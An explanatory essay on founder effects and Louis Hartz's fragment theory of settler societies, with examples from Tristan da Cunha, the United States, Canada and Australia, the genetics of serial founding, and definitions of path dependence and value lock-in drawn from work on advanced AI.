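# Founder Effects and Fragment Societies: Can a Colony's Founding Values Become a Whole Civilization's?

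## What are founder effects, fragment societies and lock-in?

A founder effect is the lasting mark left on a population by its descent from a small or unrepresentative group. Biologists use the term for genes. Historians, geographers and economists have asked whether the beliefs and laws of colonies work similarly, so that a few thousand early settlers, unlike the people they left behind, can fix the character of a society that later numbers millions. If they can, the larger question is whether a founding group could one day permanently fix the character of civilization as a whole.

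Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, is a very small colony of this kind. When the British army withdrew its garrison in 1817, a corporal named William Glass stayed behind with his family and two civilians. On 7 November the three men signed an agreement in front of the garrison's commander. Under it, they would share the cost of purchases and the ownership of everything equally, and "No member shall assume any superiority whatever". Such ideals were familiar in Europe in 1817, but no state there, least of all Britain, was run according to them.

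*Whaling History Connects Distant Communities* (2017), on the Peaceful Societies website, reports that the settlers soon found the agreement's rules on property unworkable and dropped them. It adds that after Glass died in 1853, most of his family moved to New London, a whaling port in Connecticut, apparently taking the document with them. It was found there in 1932, in the possession of an elderly granddaughter, so the islanders are unlikely to have kept to the agreement by consulting it. Yet the sociologist Peter Munch, who studied them in 1937 and 1938, described a community of equals in *Sociology of Tristan da Cunha*, descended from eight men and seven women of widely different nationalities. In *Culture and Superculture in a Displaced Community*, Munch (1964) counted equality and the absence of government among the traditions that had survived from 1817, despite a wartime garrison,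 an influx of outside teachers and administrators, and a volcanic eruption in 1961 that forced the whole community to England. The islanders pressed the British government to let them go home, and by 1963 they had returned. Munch counted communal ownership as lost, but in the 1930s he had found all the land still held in common, so it was presumably the joint purse that had lapsed.

The founders also affected the islanders' health. A review of asthma genetics, *Cysteinyl Leukotrienes Pathway Genes, Atopic Asthma and Drug Response*, puts the prevalence of asthma on Tristan at 36 per cent, whereas most large mixed populations rarely exceed 10 per cent, and more than one of the founders had the disease. The mechanism is sampling. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so fifteen founders carry thirty. If a variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies in the parent country, the chance that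 none of the thirty is that variant is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. Otherwise the founders carry at least one copy, and one in thirty is already 3.3 per cent, more than three times the frequency in the parent country. A small founding group therefore loses most rare variants and carries the few that remain at much higher frequencies.

Chance decides which rare genes a founding group carries, but its ideas may depend on more than chance, because people usually choose to emigrate and that choice may sort them by religion, wealth, temperament or politics. Selective migration, in which those who leave differ systematically from those who stay, can make even a very large founding group unrepresentative, whereas chance alone would do this only to a small one.

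Tristan is a settler colony, meaning one whose colonists come to stay and build their own society, rather than one that a foreign power holds for its trade, taxes or mines. It is unusual because nobody lived there before. Most settlers took land from other people, and Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, makes this central to the definition. He argues that settler colonialism works to dissolve native societies and builds a new colonial society on the land it seizes. He distinguishes this "logic of elimination" from genocide, though it has at times taken that form. Calling the settlers "founders" therefore reflects their point of view. Most of the colonies that matter for this subject had an older society with its own founders, whose values did not become those of the later civilization because the newcomers destroyed or displaced that society.

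Fragment society is a narrower term. The American political scientist Louis Hartz used it for a settler society founded by one part of European society and cut off from the rest. *The Founding of New Societies* (Hartz, 1964) applied the idea to the United States, Latin America, South Africa, Canada and Australia.

### Values, institutions and path dependence

Values are what people hold to be good, right or worth pursuing. Institutions are the rules and organizations through which they live together, such as courts, property law, churches and assemblies, with some means of enforcing the rules. Under the Tristan agreement, the founders' main institution, common property on fixed terms, soon failed, but a value behind it, that no islander should have authority over another, lasted for generations without any written rule. A constitution can also remain in force while the people living under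 it come to want things its drafters would have hated. So the survival of a colonial law doesn't show that the colonists' values have survived, and a custom may persist long after its legal basis has gone.

The survival of a founding value is also not enough to prove that the founders were responsible for it. Fifteen people on a remote island with little to own might have ended up as equals whoever they were, and the grandchildren of courtiers who landed there in 1817 might have been just as egalitarian. If so, the island's conditions would have produced equality even without the founders' agreement.

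The issue here is path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The economic historian Paul David gave the idea its best-known formulation in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), where he described a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, some of them largely accidental, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard, whose arrangement of letters outlived the early machines that first used it. Douglas Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that the outcome depends on the path of earlier outcomes and not simply on present conditions, so a choice made for passing reasons can persist after those reasons have gone. For a colony, the test is whether different founders on the same land, with the same climate, crops and neighbours, would have led to a different society two hundred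 years later. Nobody can run that experiment, and much of the dispute about founders is over what can substitute for it.

### Lock-in, local and global

"Lock-in" entered economics alongside path dependence. In an essay on FindLaw, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis trace the phrase "lock-in by historical events" to Brian Arthur's 1989 work. They are wary of it. They point out that every theory simplifies, so the question is whether a theory that ignores the order of events leaves out anything important.

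Writers on the far future have since given "lock-in" a wider meaning. The most widely used definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by Forethought, a research organization concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes keep more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations but still cannot foresee such things as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

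Suppose three congregations are about to sail for an empty continent, and the observer gives their religions chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent of predominating there a thousand years later. A storm then sinks the ships of the second and third congregations, and the observer revises the chances to 95, 4 and 1 per cent. On this definition, the storm has locked in the continent's religion, even though nobody intended it and the continent has no religious institutions yet.

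Lock-in in this sense need not preserve anything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count human extinction as an example. In another of their examples, many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, after which worldwide coordination is never again feasible.

Toby Ord had described lock-in in *The Precipice* (2020) as a state in which key aspects of civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because whether a change is "impossible" depends on whose options are counted, which is hard to judge when an entity was designed not to want the change. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his opinions of the moment from a society that has thought for a long time, remains open to argument, and is unlikely to be persuaded.

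In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks the definition by Finnveden and his colleagues is the best available, but he finds the word "lock-in" awkward. The word suggests there is no way out, yet some of the cases that worry him most are those in which powerful people keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely, though they could change their minds at any time. He argues that defining lock-in as a condition that very probably persists does not help much either, because a loose standard of persistence includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, and a strict one excludes a society bound to an endless cycle of boom and bust. Even the definition he prefers is imprecise, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". MacAskill concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount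 of predictable path dependence, and he uses "persistent path-dependence" as his central concept. This seems right, and it means that in the history of colonies one should ask how far a founding narrowed the range of later outcomes, and for how long, before asking whether it "locked in" anything.

The scale of lock-in also matters. Local lock-in happens within one society while others remain free to differ and compete. Japan under its policy of isolation is a fair example. It had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, and this arrangement was stable against nearly everything that could happen inside the country. But after an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who take the case from Jared Diamond, cite it as an example of outsiders upsetting a settled order but do not call it lock-in. They also mention a case in which outsiders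 had this effect without force, Bryan Caplan's argument that the mere existence of visibly richer and happier societies caused Soviet party members to lose faith in their own.

Global lock-in binds every powerful actor, so no outside society remains to challenge it. Finnveden and his co-authors care most about "global value lock-in". Before lock-in, powerful actors might come to adopt any of many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any value outside it. Finnveden and his co-authors reserve the term for conditions that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is. Two centuries of equality on Tristan is far too short to qualify.

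The definition of global value lock-in requires a reduced set of values, but not a single one. A world permanently divided among three powers, each with its own unchanging creed, would satisfy it, even though no founding group had prevailed everywhere. One group's arrangement becoming everyone's is therefore a stronger condition than global value lock-in, and presumably a less likely one.

### From one settlement to everyone

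Four things would have to happen for a founding group's arrangement to become global.

1. The founders differ from the society they left.
2. The difference outlasts them, and outlasts the arrival of other people.
3. The settlement outgrows its rivals, or fills the space that was open to them.
4. No outsider and no descendant can undo the result.

If a colony's founders are representative of their home society, the colony may still do well, but it will spread that society's values rather than distinctive ones of its own. If the founders' values do differ but die with them, or if later immigrants keep their own ways instead of adopting the established ones, the founding's influence is temporary. A settlement that keeps its founding values but stays small achieves local lock-in at most. Even if a settlement becomes dominant, its values can still be displaced by invaders, rebels or descendants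 who think differently, which is how dominance has tended to end so far.

MacAskill describes how a real founding might pass all four. The framers of the United States Constitution wrote liberal values into it, and those values have lasted some 250 years in modified but recognizable form while gaining power. If the United States were then the first to build AI far beyond human ability, and the order that followed rested on AI-run institutions based on the same ideas, the founders would have steered the very long run in a direction they preferred. MacAskill says only that this seems possible. The scenario also depends on its last stage, because 250 years of survival and growth would matter little if a later generation or a rival could still reverse them.

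The overall chance is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded, so four steps at even odds leave one chance in sixteen. The cases that follow test each step, and a colony that fails at one may still be informative about another. The steps also conflict, because a settlement trying to outgrow its rivals usually has to take in strangers, who are among the people most likely to change what the founders brought. Tristan da Cunha may have kept its equality partly because so few outsiders came to stay, but it has only a little over two hundred inhabitants.

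## What did Louis Hartz claim about settler societies, and does it hold?

Louis Hartz, a political theorist at Harvard, tried to explain why a colony's founders would differ from the society they left and why the difference would outlast them. He began with the United States, which had never produced a strong socialist movement or a European kind of conservatism that defended nobles and an established church. In *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955), he argued that both were absent because the first colonists had left Europe's old social order behind. *The Founding of New Societies* (1964) turned this into a general theory of settler societies.

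### Liberals without enemies

Hartz used "liberalism" to mean the belief, which he attached to the English philosopher John Locke, that government rests on the consent of individuals and exists to protect their liberty and property. This is broader than the left-of-centre politics that Americans have called liberal since the 1930s, and most Republicans and most Democrats are liberals in Hartz's sense. Paul Roazen, a former student who defended Hartz in a memoir for VQR, explains that Hartz used Locke's name as a symbol and made no claim about how many colonists had read him. "Feudalism" was equally loose shorthand for the order of old Europe, in which birth, church and guild fixed a person's place for life. Kloppenberg (2001), in *In Retrospect*, a historian's reassessment of the 1955 book, complains that Hartz never defined either term. That leaves a good deal of room to decide afterwards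 what counts as liberal.

Hartz started from an observation by Alexis de Tocqueville, the Frenchman who toured the United States in the 1830s and wrote that Americans were "born equal, instead of becoming so". Hartz misquoted this as "born free" at the front of his book, and the publisher had to slip a correction into new copies, but neither phrase describes the Americans who were slaves.

Hartz argued that in France a rising middle class had to break the privileges of the nobility and the Church. The attempt left behind revolutionaries who wanted to complete the revolution and a defeated aristocracy that wanted to restore the old order. The American colonists had no such order to overthrow. They abolished a few remnants of one, such as the rule that land passed whole to the eldest son, and broke up Tory estates, but their quarrel was with the empire. Their revolution left society much as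 it was, so the country developed no tradition of social revolution or of reaction against it.

Marx had treated socialism as a product of industry, in which factories create a working class that comes to see its common interest. Hartz thought that factories were not enough, because people who had never lived under ranks fixed by birth would not think of themselves as members of a class, however poor they were. *Restoration, Not Renovation* (Meynell, 2006), a Canadian defence of Hartz, explains that feudalism gave socialists an enemy and also accustomed people to thinking, as liberals did not, that society consists of classes and that it is a single body whose parts belong together. Socialists could then propose to keep the common body and abolish the ranks. American workers had inherited neither idea, and cheap land, followed by industrial wealth, gave them reason to hope that they would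 rise as individuals. This last point is hard to reconcile with Hartz's description of his method as a "single factor" analysis, because abundance might have kept American workers hopeful whatever their ancestors had believed.

Hartz did not mean this as praise. He was writing soon after Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists, and he wanted to know why a country so sure of its freedom was so frightened of dissent. He argued that Americans had never had to defend their principles against a serious opponent at home and had come to regard them as self-evident, so anyone who rejected them seemed sinful or foreign. He called this a "deep and unwritten tyrannical compulsion".

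### How a fragment hardens

In the 1964 book, Hartz described the process as almost mechanical. Part of a European nation leaves, taking with it the outlook of its own class or sect. The Puritans who left England for Massachusetts escaped William Laud, the archbishop who was persecuting them, and also everything that his kind of church and society would later provoke in England. Hartz believed that European ideologies gave rise to one another. Feudal privilege provoked the liberal attack on it. Moderate liberals supplied the arguments that the Jacobins, the radical democrats of the French Revolution, turned against them, and the Jacobins inspired the socialists. Emigrants who leave at any point in this sequence miss the rest of it, which is why Hartz wrote that "Marx fades because of the fading of Laud".

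In Hartz's account, the founders' outlook still develops. In Europe, aristocrats and socialists together kept radical democrats from power. In America they had nobody to stop them, and Hartz read both the popular democracy of Andrew Jackson's time and the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, as stages in their progress. His term "immobility" therefore means change within limits that the founding set, which is a looser claim than the word suggests and harder to refute.

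Later generations then stop seeing the founders' outlook as one among several. The first settlers still identified with the old country, but their children had never known it. The Puritans' children could not feel wholly English, since being English meant sharing a nation with the Anglicans their parents had fled, and people in England saw them as mere colonials. Only the founders' creed was fully theirs, so they made a nationality out of it. Liberalism became "Americanism", feudal Catholicism became the spirit of the French-Canadian race, and the radicalism of English working men became the Australian legend of "mateship", or loyalty among equals. The creed is most secure at this point, because the people who hold it no longer recognize it as a creed. Nearly everyone in the territory now shares it, and it feels universal because nobody nearby rejects it, but that is no evidence that it would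 appeal to people elsewhere.

Hartz wrote the chapter on the United States and recruited Richard Morse to write on Latin America, Kenneth McRae on Canada, Leonard Thompson on South Africa and Richard Rosecrance on Australia. Canada contained a French and a British fragment, and South Africa a Dutch and a British one, which makes seven fragments in all.

Hartz classed French Canada and Latin America as feudal. The French Canadians had left France before the Enlightenment and so missed the ideologies that came out of it. When revolution reached France, they held on to the divine right of kings. Latin America was harder for him to explain, because a feudal fragment should have been stable, yet the region had repeated revolutions. He offered three reasons for them. Spanish and Portuguese feudalism was already anarchic, Spain's discrimination against colonists born in America drove them towards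 Enlightenment ideas, and the settlers had absorbed conquered peoples at the bottom of the feudal order, which increased tension between the ranks. Each reason is plausible, but all three lie outside his mechanism, so knowing the founders' ideology would not have been enough to predict the region's politics.

Hartz classed the United States, English Canada and the Dutch in South Africa as liberal fragments (he usually wrote "bourgeois"), and the British in South Africa and the Australians as radical ones. Australia seems a hard case for his theory that socialism needs a feudal past, because after the strikes and depression of the 1890s its Labour Party came to dominate politics with an ease that, Hartz said, European socialists had never known. He explained that the settlers had brought the radicalism of William Cobbett, the popular journalist, and of the Chartists, who campaigned for working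 men's right to vote. This radicalism met no strong rivals in Australia and flourished. It also stayed the same, because Australians had no English-style lords and capitalists to fight and so had no use for the doctrinaire socialism that came later.

The explanation is neat, but under it a strong labour party in Australia and a weak one in the United States both confirm the theory. The two cases would be evidence only if historians could show, without relying on what happened afterwards, that Australia's settlers were more radical than America's. Australian scholars considered Hartz's account respectfully, but few adopted it.

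Hartz did not think that the fragments could stay as they were. The revolution that the settlers had fled was reaching their societies from outside, in the twentieth century from Russia and China, and their escape had "turned out to be an illusion". He expected people to panic at first. Faced with a foreign ideology, they would discover that the truths they thought universal were local, and would respond with treason trials and congressional investigations, which could not remove the foreign challenge. In the longer run, he hoped Americans might learn from the rest of the world what Europeans had learned from their own conflicts, that other people's principles could be held in good faith.

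So in Hartz's theory, founding values persist because of distance, and nothing about the values would preserve them once that distance closes. In the previous section's terms, a fragment is at most a case of local lock-in.

### Who belonged to the fragment?

Hartz says little about the people the settlers conquered. In the 1955 book he contrasted social revolution, which is internal to a nation and never quite finished, with the destruction of "forests and Indian tribes", which he thought was external and so could be completed. Boland (1995), in *U.S. Political Thought*, lecture notes for a university course in Oregon, argues that this passage is essential to the theory. For liberalism to be universal and unexamined, the settlers must have taken as little from native societies as from feudal Europe, and the killing must have left no mark on their outlook. Hartz assumed both. If Wolfe is right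 that settler societies are built around taking native land, the conquest was part of the founding, and a description of the founders' values that omits it is incomplete.

Slavery is a harder problem for the theory, because enslaved people lived inside the new society. As late as the 1970s, Hartz wrote that America was distinctive because of what the *Mayflower* had left behind in Europe. But an English ship had landed captive Africans in Virginia in 1619, a year before the *Mayflower* sailed. The colonists later created a hereditary rank of their own, in which the child of an enslaved mother was a slave for life. Rank fixed by birth was the feature of feudalism that mattered most to Hartz's argument, and a large part of the American population lived under it.

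Hartz did write about the slaveholders' ideas. One chapter of the 1955 book discussed George Fitzhugh, a southern writer who defended slavery by attacking liberalism itself and who described the northern worker's freedom as "wage slavery". Hartz treated him as an isolated figure in a region that revered Thomas Jefferson. He cited the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who refused even to argue with Fitzhugh, as the more representative American. But Garrison's contempt is poor evidence of what slaveholders believed, and Garrison himself was far from typical. Hartz gave race more attention in the 1964 book. He argued that colonists had extended to Africans and Indians doctrines first worked out among Europeans, so that Calvinist theology lay behind Dutch slavery in South Africa. He still explained race through the European creed and never treated it as a creed in its own right. Roazen recalls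 Hartz telling him quietly that he regretted having neglected race in *The Liberal Tradition*.

The political scientist Rogers Smith based a rival theory on this neglect. In *Beyond Tocqueville, Myrdal, and Hartz* (1993), he argues that Americans have had several political traditions at once. One of them is "ascriptive hierarchy", the ranking of people by traits they are born with, such as race and sex. For most of the country's history, it defined the political status of women and of racial and ethnic minorities. From a study of the years 1870 to 1920, Smith concludes that conflict among these traditions, rather than a liberal consensus, produced American political culture, often in contradictory forms.

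A defender of Hartz could reply that racism was a failure to live up to liberal principles rather than a tradition. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal had said something close to this in the 1940s. In slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2013), a lecturer explains that Myrdal attributed racism to ignorance or selfishness and thought even racists knew it violated the national creed, whereas Smith thought it had its own intellectual justifications and gave its believers a sense of a natural order. Smith's view is more convincing, because people who write laws, sermons and scientific treatises to defend a hierarchy are not merely failing to act on a belief in equality.

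If Smith is right, founders may still matter a great deal, since slavery and racial law were also lasting founding institutions. But Hartz expected a fragment to stay fixed because its creed had no rival at home. A society founded with two incompatible traditions has that rival from the start, and its founders cannot have determined which would prevail.

### The American record

Historians distrusted the argument from the start. According to Kloppenberg, Marvin Meyers pointed out that Tocqueville had given weight to religion, English law, slavery, the position of women and the pattern of settlement, as well as the lack of an aristocracy. Leonard Krieger objected that Hartz had no European norm for America to depart from. Liberty and democracy had counted for less in Europe the further east one went, so European nations might differ from one another as much as Europe differed from America.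 Hartz replied that comparison was bound to make domestic struggles look small. Any comparison made from far enough away will do that, so the effect doesn't show that the distant view is right.

Kloppenberg's own objection is that American politics was about much more than property. Before the Civil War, courts upheld economic regulation across many areas of life on the ground that the people's welfare came first. The revolutionary generation had no enthusiasm for pure self-interest (John Adams described banking as a series of larcenies). Because its members couldn't agree on final principles, they designed institutions for reaching compromises that later generations could reopen. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt won re-election on a platform that promised Americans a job with a living wage, housing and medical care. Congress defeated the programme, as one would expect from Hartz's theory. But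 Kloppenberg blames the early Cold War's aversion to government and southern Democrats' hostility to equal treatment of Black Americans, causes that fit Smith's account better than Hartz's.

Locke's own involvement in America helps Hartz a little. His friend Lord Shaftesbury invited him to write a constitution for the colony of Carolina, and he produced what Kloppenberg calls a semi-feudal fantasy, with nothing of Hartz's "Locke" in it. The colonists never fully adopted it, so this attempt to establish an aristocracy in America failed. But settlers who could get their own land had good reason to refuse a lord whatever their philosophy, a rival explanation discussed in a later section.

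Other critics accepted that the American founders had a shared outlook but denied that it was Locke's. Bernard Bailyn (1967) and J. G. A. Pocock (1975) argued that the revolutionaries drew on an older republican tradition, concerned with civic virtue and with the corruption that turns free states into tyrannies. Meynell replies that Locke also feared tyranny, and that the Americans' remedy, a written contract between citizens and government, belongs to the Enlightenment rather than to Machiavelli's Italy. He adds that Pocock misread Hartz as claiming that America had no ideology, when Hartz's complaint was that it had only one. Meynell is right about the misreading, but his reply only narrows the disagreement. Kloppenberg thinks the founders' liberalism was mixed with republican and religious values, which would again mean that liberalism had rivals within American society.

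Philip Abbott's *Still Louis Hartz after All These Years* (2005) is the most direct defence of Hartz. Abbott identifies two charges against him, that he ignored the diversity of American thought, especially on race, and that he exaggerated the consensus. Abbott answers that the critics rely almost entirely on selected periods of early American history, and that Hartz's concepts still give the most compelling account of recent politics. To test this, he uses those concepts to construct a plausible interpretation of the 1960s.

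This is a weak test, because a supporter of Smith could plausibly interpret the same decade too. It also leaves out the theory's claim about founders. A liberal consensus in the 1960s could have come from two world wars, the Cold War or mass schooling. If the critics are right that no such consensus existed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the founders cannot have handed it down.

### Canada's "tory touch"

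Canada is closer to a controlled comparison. English Canada shares a continent, a language and much of its ancestry with the United States, but it has had a lasting social democratic party. Hartz classed both as liberal fragments, so he had to explain the difference.

Gad Horowitz, a Canadian political scientist, kept Hartz's mechanism but argued in a 1966 essay that English Canada was a liberal fragment with a "tory touch". Preece, a critic, reports that Horowitz defined traditional tory ideas as "corporate-organic-collectivist" and liberal ones as rationalist, egalitarian and individualist. The loyalists, colonists who sided with the Crown in the American Revolution and many of whom moved north, brought a little of the feudal view of society as one body. On Hartz's own reasoning, that was enough for socialism to grow from. Meynell, who accepts this, stresses that staying loyal was a deliberate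 commitment to ideals that the revolution threatened. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Red Tory*, Horowitz also popularized the name "Red Tory" for conservatives who cared more for the common good than for free enterprise. He applied it to George Grant, the philosopher whose *Lament for a Nation* (1965) mourned the defeat of Canadian nationalism.

Rod Preece attacked the idea as a myth in 1977. Horowitz answered that he had never called liberalism alien to Canadian conservatism and had described it as the main component. Preece wrote in *Tory Myth and Conservative Reality* that this defence conceded everything an opponent might wish to dispute. Horowitz (1978) replied to a dozen years of criticism in *Notes on "Conservatism, Liberalism and Socialism in Canada"*. The argument over origins continues, and McKinnell (2025), in *The Surface of Things*, calls Grant's understanding of how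 Canada began fundamentally flawed.

The quarrel has lasted partly because nobody has said how much toryism makes a "touch" or how to measure it. The argument also has an internal problem, because many of the loyalists came from the colonies that Hartz regarded as purely liberal. If they held enough tory belief to seed a socialist movement in Canada, those colonies had contained it too, and lost it when the loyalists left. The liberal purity of the United States would then owe as much to that emigration in the 1780s as to the voyage of the first settlers. British workers who moved to Canada much later could instead have brought socialism with them, in which case the founders had little to do with it. Even Meynell thinks the inheritance is fading, since in his view Canada's new Conservative Party has effectively silenced the old toryism.

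### What could count against the theory?

Historians can test some of Hartz's claims. They can compare the emigrants' occupations, churches and reading with those of the people who stayed, and check whether doctrines that arose in Europe after a colony's founding won fewer followers in the colony than in the parent country. Even with only seven fragments, these comparisons would be informative if whoever classified the founders didn't know how the society turned out. But Hartz already knew each fragment's later history when he identified its ideology, which is roughly what the historian Adrienne Koch meant when she wrote that his method reaffirmed assumptions he was obliged to establish.

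The idea that people take a founding ideology for granted and no longer argue about it is much harder to check. Hartz wrote that the European ideologies in the fragments "have lost the need for shouting", and he took this as proof of their power. When Americans did shout, as in the McCarthy years, he took that as proof as well. He placed fierce disputes over slavery or the power of the banks inside the consensus, so they did not count against it either. Roazen defends Hartz by saying that he was describing the boundary within which Americans fought and never denied that they fought. Looking for a boundary is reasonable, but one has to say in advance what would lie outside it. Hartz himself placed Fitzhugh outside it but decided that Fitzhugh didn't matter.

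A larger gap in Hartz's theory concerns later immigrants. His mechanism depends on settlers leaving Europe's quarrels behind, but millions more Europeans crossed the Atlantic in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many came from countries with a feudal past, and some were socialists, so distance cannot explain why their ideas failed to spread. The theory requires assimilation, meaning that later arrivals or their children adopt the established culture, and Hartz's only explanation for this is the pressure to conform that he described in 1955. He was himself an example, a son of Russian immigrants who grew up in Omaha and became the leading interpreter of America's Lockean creed. The theory depends heavily on whether immigrants' descendants generally come to share the first settlers' outlook, which surveys and censuses can address.

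Hartz's expectation about contact with the outside world is the closest he came to a prediction. Quebec seems to support it, since much of its old Catholic order gave way within a few years after 1960. But he never said how much contact would be enough or how long the change would take, so if Quebec had not changed, he could have said that it had not yet had enough contact.

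## Does repeated founding narrow values as it narrows genes?

Hartz explained the uniformity of settler societies by the kind of people who left Europe. Genetics offers a mechanism that works whoever leaves. A small founding group loses some of its parent population's variety by chance, as on Tristan. When a few people from each settlement found the next, these losses accumulate, which biologists call a serial founder effect. If opinions behaved like genes, a long enough chain of colonies would end in near-unanimity even if nobody wanted it.

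### What founding does to genes

The Tristan calculation applies to any colony. N unrelated founders bring 2N copies of a gene. If a variant makes up a share p of the copies in the parent population, the colony lacks it with probability (1 − p)²ᴺ. A colony of ten founders has a 36 per cent chance of lacking a variant at 5 per cent, and a colony of fifty has a 0.6 per cent chance.

Biologists often measure the remaining variety by expected heterozygosity, the probability that two copies of a gene drawn at random from a population are different variants. It equals one minus the sum of the squared frequencies of the variants, so two equally common variants give 0.5. If N people found a colony, two copies drawn from their first generation of children have probability 1/2N of descending from the same founding copy and therefore matching. Otherwise they descend from two different founding copies,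 which differ with probability H₀, the heterozygosity of the parent population. The colony's heterozygosity is therefore H₀(1 − 1/2N), and after k foundings in a row, each by N people, it is H₀(1 − 1/2N)ᵏ.

A single founding by ten people keeps 95 per cent of the parent population's heterozygosity, because the rare variants the founders are likely to lack contributed little to it. Fifty successive foundings of that size would leave about 8 per cent. The formula counts only the loss in the first generation after each founding, so a colony that stays small for long loses more.

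Ramachandran, Deshpande and colleagues (2005), in *Support from the relationship of genetic and geographic distance in human populations*, looked for this pattern in the settlement of the world. They examined 1,027 people from 53 populations at 783 places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a variable number of times. They measured each population's distance from Addis Ababa along routes that avoid large bodies of water and reach the Americas through eastern Siberia. Heterozygosity fell steadily along these routes, and distance accounted for 76 per cent of its variation between populations. They then repeated the calculation from 4,210 possible starting points, and distance from any of the 936 points in Africa accounted for more of the variation than distance from any point elsewhere.

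In their simulation, 100 successive foundings by 250 people each reproduced the total fall in heterozygosity they had observed, 0.12 from a starting value of about 0.77. The formula gives a similar loss of 18 per cent, since (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ is 0.82, compared with about 16 per cent observed. But only the ratio of foundings to founders matters much for the fit. Two hundred foundings by 500 people would fit about as well, so the size of the founding parties can't be inferred from the data.

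The simulated colonies also never exchanged people after their founding, but real populations did. Shriner, Tekola-Ayele and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient Human Migration after Out-of-Africa*, found four episodes of later mixing in data from 3,528 people, so human ancestry isn't a simple branching tree. Despite that mixing, the genetic gradient left by repeated founding is still visible in living people after tens of thousands of years.

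### The same sums for opinions

For opinions, the simplest assumption is that each person holds one view on a question, so the exponent is N instead of 2N. The table gives the chance that a party drawn at random includes nobody who holds a view held by 5 per cent of the parent society. The last column gives the chance that a view held by 30 per cent of the parent society has a majority in the party.

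| Founders | A 5 per cent view is missing | A 30 per cent view has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |

Chance can make a group of ten people quite unlike their country, but it has little effect on a group of a hundred. Repeated founding also has little effect unless the groups are small. Twenty successive foundings by 1,000 people each would reduce the probability that two random colonists disagree by only 2 per cent, whereas twenty foundings by ten people would reduce it by 88 per cent.

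Counting individual founders can understate the role of chance, because people emigrate in families. If a hundred colonists belong to twenty households and each household shares a religion, the party amounts to twenty random draws, and the chance of missing a 5 per cent denomination rises from 0.006 to 0.36. Even so, a party large enough to sustain itself is usually too large for chance to narrow its opinions much. The anthropologist Cameron Smith reports in Scientific American's *An Evolutionary Biologist Imagines the Future Traits of Space Colonists* that several anthropologists put the smallest population with a healthy gene pool at about 500. If 500 people were chosen at random, the chance that none of them held a view shared by one person in a hundred would be less than 1 per cent. Tristan da Cunha survived with far fewer founders, though one result was a high rate of asthma.

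If a large colony differs from its parent society, the difference therefore needs some other cause, and the obvious one is selective migration. If 5 per cent of a country belongs to a sect whose members are twenty times as likely to emigrate as everyone else, they will make up about 51 per cent of the emigrants, whether 1,000 or 100,000 people leave. Hartz's fragments held thousands of people, so if they were as distinctive as he thought, he was right to look for the reason in who had left and when.

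### Chance and advantage at an expanding edge

These sums treat every member of a colony as a possible founder of the next. But when a population spreads outwards, the people near its edge do most of the founding, and there may be few of them even if the colony is large. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2008), using two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. They mixed the strains, put a drop of about a million cells on a plate of nutrient jelly and watched the colony grow for four days. The middle stayed a fine speckle of both colours, but the area around it divided into broad wedges, each of a single colour.

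The colony grew outwards only from a band of cells about 0.07 millimetres deep at its rim, so each new ring descended from whichever cells were outermost. Once one colour had filled a stretch of the rim by chance, the other could not return to it. The borders between wedges wandered as the colony grew, and where two borders met, the wedge between them lost contact with the rim and stopped growing. Bacteria from the successful wedges grew no better than the ancestral strain, so the wedges had succeeded by luck. In a colony that began with 95 per cent of one strain and 5 per cent of the other, two spots of the minority strain still grew into wedges that reached the edge.

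When the two colours began in equal numbers, neither took over the whole plate. As a circular colony widens, the borders between colours move apart faster than they wander, so they stop colliding and the surviving wedges become permanent. On a front of fixed width, Hallatschek and colleagues expected the borders to keep colliding until one colour remained. The shape of the frontier decides whether chance leaves a patchwork of uniform regions or a single uniform population. A widening frontier makes it harder for a founding group to establish its own arrangement everywhere, because its rivals survive too.

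Bacteria that differ only in colour have no advantage over each other, but human pioneers may have one over the people behind them. Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues (2011), in *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage*, reconstructed the settlement of the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region of Quebec from genealogies of more than a million people between 1686 and 1960. Most of the region's present population descends from people who lived on or close to the advancing edge of settlement. According to *Evolution during human colonizations* (2011), a research institute's announcement of the study, women at the edge married about a year earlier than women in the older districts, and had 15 per cent more children and 20 per cent more children who went on to marry. Laurent Excoffier, one of the geneticists, explained that more farmland was available at the edge, so people could marry younger.

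*The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome*, a study of Quebec genealogies, finds that immigrants after the 1750s brought more new family lines than the first settlers had, but contributed much less to the gene pool of the mid-twentieth century. Much of the territory was full when they arrived, and many failed to settle.

If parents pass their beliefs to their children as reliably as their genes, the first settlers' beliefs would multiply in the same way, even in a colony too large for sampling to matter. The Quebec records contain a hint of such inheritance. At the edge of settlement, but not in the older districts, the daughters of large families tended to have large families themselves. The data don't show whether they inherited a custom, a physical constitution or simply access to land.

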